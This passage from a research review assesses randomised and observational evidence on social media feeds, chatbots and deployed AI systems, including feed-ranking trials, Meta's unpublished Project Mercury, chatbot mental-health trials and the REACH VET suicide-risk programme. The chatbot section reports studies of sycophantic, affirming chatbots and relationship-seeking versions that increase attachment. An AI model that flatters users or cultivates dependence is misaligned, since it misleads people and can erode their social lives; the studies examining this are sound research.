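| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
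| Belief that criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.124* | +0.017 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. The group that had it switched off was large enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

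The accounts that people followed may explain this result. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from those accounts. If so, the earlier Facebook experiments could not have detected the full effect of Facebook's algorithm, because their participants had already been using it.

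The explanation is uncertain. Only 1,206 people in the study had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and X has changed since 2023. Whether a shift in political opinion is good or bad depends on the reader's politics, but the researchers would not have detected the shift from the engagement figures or the well-being questions.

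### Designing a less hostile feed

Other researchers have tested their own rankings without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. For about a week they showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. They measured affective polarisation and emotions. According to Stray and colleagues, the experiment reduced polarisation by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

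The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was longer and covered more outcomes. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new algorithms, chose three and added two of their own. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and another did this while also moving insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a Republican supporting abortion rights. The last added news from reliable sources. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer.

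The planned main analysis compared all five algorithms together with the platforms' own ranking. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors:

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
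| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Knowledge of the news | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |
| Support for political violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to +0.071 |

Answers to short questions in the feed also showed no significant effect on negative emotions. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32, about a tenth of the average. A company judging the new algorithms only by time spent would have rejected them on Facebook and accepted them on X.

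Polarisation fell and trust rose, but people's experiences on the platforms got worse. The experience score combined reports of meaningful connections and useful learning with reports of upsetting or harmful content. Most of the decline came from the algorithm that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts the user did not follow, and may have pushed out posts that people valued. Demoting insults and outrage while promoting constructive posts reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations and increased trust, with no significant decline in people's experiences.

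The evidence for a reduction in polarisation is weaker than the evidence for a decline in experiences. With ten primary outcomes, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.005 or less. The p-values are about 0.02 for polarisation and about 0.002 for experiences. But the earlier result on X makes a real reduction in polarisation more plausible. About half of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which the index counts as an improvement, just as it counts feeling warmer towards the other party.

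Participants' knowledge of the news did not rise, even with the algorithm that added news. Among participants who were not Democrats, the five algorithms together lowered news knowledge by 0.15 standard deviations, a drop that does not appear in the average for all participants. This result is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers compared many subgroups, so it needs a new test.

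### What these experiments miss

An experiment on scattered users cannot measure effects that appear only when everyone changes. Let Y(d, s) be a person's average well-being, where d is 1 if that person leaves a platform and 0 if they stay, and s is the share of other users who leave. A deactivation experiment measures

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

but closing the platform would have the effect

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

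The difference, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), is a spillover between users. Suppose teenagers at a school rate their lives at 7.0 on average when they all use an app. A teenager who leaves while the others stay drops to 6.8, because friends still arrange everything on the app. If they all left, they would arrange things in other ways and average 7.3. The experiment would find that leaving does harm, although closing the app would raise their average rating.

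Spillovers can also change what people post. If every feed demoted insults, politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect on polarisation if a platform adopted their algorithms. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. Writers might instead learn to phrase hostile posts in ways that the algorithms still rank highly.

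Researchers could measure some spillovers by randomising whole schools or towns, but they would need many, because people in the same place influence one another. A law against hateful posts changes feeds for a whole country at once, but there is no randomised control group.

These experiments also left out non-users. They measured participants' self-reported moods and opinions, but did not follow participants' families or the people attacked in hostile posts. If a feed made its users more willing to support violence, the experiments could miss the harm because the victims might never have used the app.

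Slow effects are also hard to detect. The 2020 deactivation study measured the effect of five extra weeks away from the platform, which may be too short to rebuild friendships or lose touch with people. Six months is long enough for most users to adjust to a new ranking, but too short to show how a feed affects someone who grows up with it. The deactivation study and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited only adults, so they cannot settle the debate about how feeds affect teenagers.

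People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main sample. The study included only people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so it excluded anyone who valued it more than that. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as race, education and time on the platform, but could not adjust for unobserved reasons for refusing. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, more than 17,000 people installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in all the groups, which helps keep the comparison between them fair, but the volunteers may still not be typical users.

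### Meta's unpublished experiment

Platforms can avoid some of these problems because they control the feed and can observe every user, but they can also decide which results to publish. US school districts and other plaintiffs have sued Meta over harm to young people's mental health. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the districts' filings describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

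According to the filings, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings. Internally, it attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a similar explanation in public. Fast Company reported that he suggested the study was flawed because it had not overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to. The filings also show that some of Meta's staff rejected this explanation.

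Stone's objection is reasonable, since people know when they have quit Facebook, but it was a reason to run a better experiment. The academic study of the same year did this by having the control group quit for a week as well, and it still found a small improvement in mood. It did not measure loneliness or social comparison, so it cannot confirm Project Mercury's other findings.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of publishing only the more favourable part of a survey. According to The Markup (2026), they say Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%. The company's published research gave 3.1% as an upper estimate for all problematic use. If the claim is correct, the published figure depended on the severity threshold Meta chose.

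These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit, which has an interest in quoting the most damaging documents. In a separate case, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of its platforms in August 2026 by agreeing to a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). The agreement requires new child-safety measures, but it does not settle the scientific question of how the platforms affect their users.

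Project Mercury illustrates a problem with relying on a company's published research. If a company runs ten sound experiments and publishes only the five that find no harm, each published result can be accurate while the overall picture is wrong. In the 2020 election partnership, the academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication, but such agreements require the company's consent. Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments without that consent. However, extensions miss the phone apps where most people use social media, and recruiting participants for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000.

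## Randomised experiments on chatbots and AI assistants

Chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety have reduced symptoms in several randomised trials. Trials of general-purpose chatbots have found little effect on mental health and mixed effects on loneliness. In one experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Each trial measures effects only relative to its comparison group, which may have used a different version of the chatbot, done something else, or carried on using AI as before.

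### Comparing versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 adults were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

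Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. The trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. The researchers note that holidays or the season could also explain the changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with others. This finding, widely reported in newspapers, is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the form of the chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but this could not account for later events. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, for example, they would probably become lonelier and also talk to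 the chatbot more. Heavy use would then be associated with loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect.

Critics of the study raised the same objection. They added that the effects were tiny and that the average use, five minutes a day, seemed too little to make anyone lonely. They recommended analysing each person's change in loneliness instead of the final score, but this would not solve the problem, since the person whose relationship ended would also show a rise. They also argued that the study's main message should be the overall fall in loneliness. But that fall has no comparison group, so it is no better evidence of benefit than the link with heavy use is of harm. Researchers could settle whether heavier use increases loneliness by randomising how long people talk, for example by asking some to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

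Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. If longer conversations make people lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the harm that a voice causes. A company choosing between voice and text would need the unadjusted difference, which includes the effect of the extra time.

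Other researchers have varied how a chatbot treats its users. Chatbots often agree with people more than they should, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophancy on 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Most participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot four times a week, while a control group had no chatbot. The chatbot affirmed some users' views, stayed neutral with others and challenged the rest.

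People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with others. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs a second test. Three of the four primary outcomes showed no clear difference, including how well participants felt other people understood them. On the fourth, people with the affirming chatbot came closer to rating it equal to friends and family as a source of personal advice.

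This comparison does not show whether the affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The control group could help answer that, but the paper's main results compare the two chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Uncritical agreement is more likely to do harm there than in a conversation about what to cook.

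In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the affirming one. More of them said that it understood them best than said that it gave the most useful advice. A company that chose its chatbot by user preference would therefore have picked the version whose users were less satisfied with their social lives.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled friendliness more finely. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity associated with seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it at different strengths to make five versions of a chatbot. These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028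 British adults to one version for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. They also randomised whether people talked about personal and emotional topics or politics.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. These versions also made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, which overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot after a month.

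The friendlier versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to mental health after a month. The effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). For loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month.

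An average can still hide a minority who react badly. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. They estimated that the friendlier versions produced one extra such person for every 23 users. The evidence for that figure is borderline, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase.

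The topic also had a small effect. People who talked about emotional subjects for a month ended with worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, and the political group was better off. But the researchers had not randomised people between the month-long study and the single conversation, so this is weak evidence that talking about politics with a chatbot improves emotional health.

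### Advice and small talk

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in that study and also led one on personal advice, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 2,302 British people to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. The problem group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation and about the same at follow-up.

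Luettgau and colleagues conclude that following the advice does not improve wellbeing, but their design supports only the claim that advice did no more good than a chat about hobbies. The comparison would also have shown no difference if both conversations had helped equally.

The study also shows how a randomised trial can contain misleading comparisons. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this does not show that the advice worked, because the gap was at least as large between people who followed tips about their hobbies and those who did not. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes both took the advice and felt better, whatever the advice was.

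More than 60% of participants followed advice even when a wrong decision would have had serious consequences. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that follows users of personalised chatbots over time, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. Giving it these details also improved wellbeing at follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group.

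### Comparing a chatbot with something else

People who talk to a chatbot could have spent the time on something else, so a useful trial gives the control group a realistic alternative. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes such a trial with 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal.

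Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who chatted with a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Yet students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. If the researchers had used mood as a surrogate for loneliness, they would have expected the chatbot to help.

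Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers think students who texted Sam may have missed the chance to support someone in return. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, and students who texted a classmate had also met someone they might see again. With about 99 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, assuming the starting scores added no precision, so it could have missed a modest advantage of the chatbot over the journal. The researchers also suggest that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends.

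A chatbot can also encourage people to see each other. The app Flourish includes an AI coach that suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 486 students at three American colleges either the app or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly more with the app. The app also improved positive mood, belonging and resilience, and prevented declines in mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. It had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

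The six significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 in the paper's summary of results. None would remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the 12 outcomes. All six favour the app, which is some evidence of a real effect, although the outcomes are related and would tend to change together. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

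A waiting list is also a lenient comparison, because only the students who receive the app have a reason to expect improvement. The same caution applies to Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues designed. Their four-week trial enrolled 210 adults with serious symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that symptoms fell more with the chatbot than on the waiting list.

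A trial of university students in psychological distress compared 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform to 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports lower anxiety with the AI. The investigators still think such a system is probably best used as an addition to other care or an early form of help, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

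### Two trials with broader outcomes

The trials above mostly measured how people felt, but a trial in Mexico also measured what they did. Zijtregtop summarises it in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*. Manuela Angelucci and colleagues recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and offered a random group of them free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and audio exercises.

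Over six months, mental health improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the share of women with at least moderate depression fell by 12.6 percentage points. The women with the app also slept more, went out more often, spent less time on heavy social media use and missed fewer days of work. The share in psychotherapy rose by 5 points, so on average the app did not displace professional care, a harm that a trial measuring only symptoms could easily have missed.

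The share of women actively using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 22% after three months, yet the benefits lasted, and longer access brought no further gain. A company that judged the app by retention would have concluded that it was failing. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot, because the women received the whole app.

Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports a trial of a maternal health chatbot that found no benefit among 400 participants after 12 months. The two groups differed by only 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points on a 27-point depression scale. The trial also found no difference in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep.

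If the groups were equal in size and everyone answered, the trial had about an 85% chance of detecting a mental-health effect as large as the one in Mexico. It was much less able to detect changes in emergency visits. If a fifth of the control group made an emergency visit, 200 people per group would be enough to detect a fall in that share by half, but not by a quarter. The null result therefore makes a large mental-health benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a useful or harmful change in emergency care.

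These two results may be compatible. The Mexican researchers chose women who were already distressed, and their app was built around a form of therapy. A chatbot for maternal health has a wider purpose, and people who feel well at the start have little room to improve. Across these trials, the clearest gains were among people with symptoms who used therapeutic products. But the trials also differed in their control groups, countries and length, so the pattern could have other causes.

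### Taking AI away

Most people use AI assistants for work and information, and many use them daily. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomised 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services. As in the 2020 Facebook experiment, the researchers paid both groups to stop, to limit expectation effects.

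Intervals are not available for every outcome, but the p-values below come from before any correction for multiple tests:

| Effect of stopping for 14 days instead of one | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people seen each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
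| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. Average time spent socialising did not differ clearly between the groups, although the gap widened over the two weeks.

Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers therefore suspect that AI subtly displaces contact with other people, as when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking their mother. In written comments, 8% of the people who stopped using AI for two weeks described turning to others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and more described making an effort to see or talk to people. Another 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

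The loneliness result is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues did not correct it for multiple tests, because they had registered loneliness and mood as separate predictions. A Bonferroni correction for just those two would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.025, and the p-value of 0.028 would not have met it. But they had predicted the direction of the effect in advance, and several measures of social contact changed in a way that fits it. They departed from their registered plan by analysing all the surveys together instead of comparing the first with the last, but a check closer to the original plan gave an effect of similar size.

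By the final survey of the main study, 86% of the 14-day group were still answering, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The 14-day group may have had more reason to stay, since its members could earn an $80 bonus, while those in the one-day group could earn less than $6.

By a rough calculation, if the one-day group had kept as many people as the other, the extra respondents would have made up about a seventh of it. Their loneliness would need to have fallen about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's to cancel the whole effect, which seems unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations would make the result statistically non-significant.

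Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. By then, 442 of the 625 participants were still answering (76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group). The larger difference in loneliness could mean that the benefit grew, or that the people who remained differed from those who stopped answering.

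The explanation for a lasting effect is also unclear. People in the 14-day group reported still using AI less than people in the one-day group did. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was too small and uncertain to confirm this.

The study included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on ChatGPT would probably refuse, and someone strongly attached to it might too. The effect on these people could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. The researchers screened 7,900 people to find 1,250 who met all their conditions, and half of those took part.

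Working time did not fall, but the researchers did not measure how much work people got done. Someone who spent eight hours writing a report without AI would have recorded the same working time even if the report was worse. The experiment is evidence that ordinary AI use slightly harms some people's social lives, but it cannot show whether that harm outweighs the benefits to them.

### Practice scores and exam scores

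It is easier to test people with and without AI in schools, because schools already give exams. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in maths lessons with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered questions much as ChatGPT does. A second group used a version that gave hints teachers had helped to design and avoided giving away the answer. The control group had only their books and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

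| Compared with the control group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students learned less with the ordinary chatbot, but a school that judged it by practice scores would have bought it. Asking the students would not have revealed the harm either, because they did not think they had learned less. With the hints, practice scores more than doubled and most of the harm was prevented, but there was no detectable gain in learning.

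Newer trials suggest that the effect depends on what the AI leaves for the learner to do. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught physics to Harvard students with an AI tutor that guided them through problems one step at a time. The students learned more than in a well-taught class, and in less time. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without one.

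All three trials tested people soon after they had practised, so they don't show whether a student who did badly would catch up by the end of term or fall further behind as each lesson builds on the last. They also don't show what happens to skills that people already have. Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues reported feeling more competent after their two-week break from AI, but the researchers did not test their competence.

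### What the trials measured

The table shows the main results by part of life. A dash means that the published accounts used here give no separate result.

| Trial | Length | Mood and mental health | Loneliness and social contact | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: voice or text | 4 weeks | – | Less lonely with voice, after adjusting for time spent | Less dependence with voice, after the same adjustment |
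| Ibrahim and colleagues: affirming or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Felt better after conversations; no difference in emotional wellbeing | Less satisfied with social contact; same time with others | No difference in intellectual humility |
| Kirk and colleagues: friendly or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | Slightly better mood after conversations; no difference in mental health | No difference | More attachment to the chatbot |
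| Luettgau and colleagues: advice or hobbies | One conversation, then 2 to 3 weeks | Lower at first, then no difference | – | More people followed advice |
| UBC: chatbot or journal | 2 weeks | Less negative mood | No difference | – |
| Cachia and colleagues: Flourish or waiting list | 6 weeks | Better mood; no difference in depression or anxiety | Less lonely | No difference in academic confidence |
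| Xi: Therabot or waiting list | 4 weeks | Fewer symptoms | – | – |
| ReachMD: AI platform or group therapy | 12 weeks | Less anxiety | – | – |
| Zijtregtop: Mindsurf or no access | 6 months | Better | Went out more often | More sleep and therapy; fewer missed workdays |
| Gallagher: maternal health chatbot | 12 months | No difference | – | No difference in sleep, emergency visits or other care |
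| Zhao and colleagues: 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks, then 2 more | No difference | Less lonely; more contact in person | No difference in working time |
| Bastani and colleagues: ordinary chatbot or none | Four lessons | – | – | Better practice scores; worse exam scores |

Few of these trials measured both wellbeing and skills. A student who uses one chatbot for both homework and company could become less lonely and worse at maths, and none of the trials would detect both changes. Hardly any measured the accuracy of people's beliefs, the quality of their work, how much they spent or their physical health. The maternal health trial's count of emergency visits was the closest measure to an all-cause outcome.

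These experiments also collected almost no information from anyone except the user. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their friends, but did not ask the friends the same question. The affirming chatbot's advice was more self-focused than the neutral one's, so a partner or colleague might have noticed an effect that the user did not.

Severe harm is too rare for trials of this size to detect. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a mental-health crisis in a given month and a chatbot doubles that risk. A trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, more than ten times as many as Kirk and colleagues had in total in their month-long trial. Researchers also have to protect their participants. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and estimated that 22 of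 their 2,302 participants would otherwise have received at least one. Their trial therefore tested a safer product than the one the public was using.

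## Studies of deployed systems without randomisation

Hospitals, schools and platforms often adopt an AI system everywhere at once, which leaves no randomised control group. Researchers then have to compare the people it selected with people it did not select, or with records from before it existed. These studies can include far more people than most trials, and some count deaths or crimes. But the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. After the US veterans' health service adopted a suicide-risk model, recorded suicide attempts fell among the patients it flagged, but researchers detected no change in deaths.

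### Answered and unanswered alerts

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares patients in a South Korean hospital by whether staff responded to the model's alert. The alert went off in 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.7% of them died in hospital, compared with 2.7% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, department and a few other characteristics, the risk of death was 35% lower when staff responded, with an interval from 2% to 68% lower.

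This comparison could favour the alert even if the alert had no effect. Patients who survived the day had 24 hours in which to get a response, while a patient who died an hour after the alert, before anyone could act, would presumably have counted as having no response. The hospital's response team also worked only during the day on weekdays, so unanswered alerts may have been more common at night and at weekends, when other care can differ too. However, patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert went off, so staff were not simply choosing the healthier ones. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the alert.

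The comparison would be fairer if the patients who got no response had missed it for a reason unrelated to their health. The evaluators of the veterans' programme found such patients in old records.

### How the veterans' programme was evaluated

Each month, the REACH VET programme uses a model to identify, from health records, the patients in the top 0.1% of suicide risk at each of 141 veterans' health facilities. A coordinator notifies each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more help, such as a written plan for staying safe in a crisis.

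McCarthy and colleagues compared patients' care in the six months before the model flagged them with the six months after. Psychiatric hospital admissions fell by an average of 0.77 per patient. But the model uses recent health care to predict risk, so it tends to flag people just after an unusually bad period. Many of them would have needed less hospital care in the next six months anyway, because extreme values tend to move back towards the average (regression to the mean).

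To measure how much admissions fall without the programme, the researchers ran the same model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed. The model picked out patients who would have qualified, but no coordinator had been told about them. Their admissions fell by 0.72, nearly as much as those of patients in the programme.

The remaining difference of 0.05 could have come from other changes in veterans' care between the two periods. The researchers therefore added patients from both periods whose risk was just too low for the programme (in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%).

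| Change in psychiatric admissions per patient after the model flagged them | Before the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of risk | −0.72 | −0.77 | −0.05 |
| Next 0.2% | −0.57 | −0.55 | +0.02 |

If D is the average change in a group from the six months before flagging to the six months after, the estimated effect is

[D(top, with) − D(top, before)] − [D(next, with) − D(next, before)]

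This is a triple difference because each D is a difference. The rounded figures in the table give −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07. The published estimate is −0.06, or −0.08 after adjusting for age and sex (interval −0.10 to −0.05). The programme therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the fall in admissions that a simple before-and-after study would have attributed to it.

The same method gave small improvements in several other outcomes. Patients completed 0.31 more outpatient appointments and spent 0.03 fewer days in emergency departments. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 2 percentage points more than expected, or by 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. The 2-point figure is safer because it follows directly from the group averages, and there is no obvious reason why the adjustment should more than double it.

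A triple difference assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the two risk groups would have changed in the same way in both periods. Researchers can check this by looking for different trends before the model flagged anyone. McCarthy and colleagues examined four earlier half-years and found that a simpler comparison, with only two differences, failed the check for most outcomes. The triple difference did better, but small, statistically significant differences in earlier trends remained for everything except appointments. The narrow intervals therefore understate the uncertainty in the estimates for admissions and suicide attempts.

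Deaths are also a more reliable outcome than suicide attempts, because records of attempts depend on staff hearing about them. McCarthy and colleagues point out that closer attention to flagged patients could uncover more attempts, which would hide part of the benefit.

### Deaths among the veterans

Everyone was alive when the model flagged them, so there was no earlier death rate to subtract. For deaths, the researchers had to use the simpler method with two differences, called difference-in-differences. They compared the two risk groups' death rates with and without the programme. These figures cover the patients for whom they had causes of death:

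| Died within six months | Top 0.1%, before | Top 0.1%, with programme | Next 0.2%, before | Next 0.2%, with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Other external causes | 0.38% | 0.52% | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| All other causes | 1.28% | 1.43% | 2.35% | 2.62% |
| All causes | 1.92% | 2.23% | 2.83% | 3.20% |

Deaths from accidents and other external causes rose by more than a third in the top group, and by about as much in the group that was not in the programme. A before-and-after study of the top group alone might have led researchers to attribute the rise to the programme.

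In the larger set of patients with a known date of death or survival, the programme's estimated effect on all-cause mortality was a fall of 0.09 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.21 points. Relative to the base rate of 2.2%, that interval runs from about a sixth fewer deaths to about a tenth more. The paper also reports an interval adjusted for age and sex that is about 30 times narrower. Adjusting for two characteristics could not add that much precision, so the unadjusted interval is more reliable.

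The estimated effect on suicide was a rise of 0.05 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.15. The study was far too small to reliably detect even a one-fifth fall in suicides, so this result does not show that the programme failed.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the analysis to patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the programme:

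| Ratio of death rates (95% interval) | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
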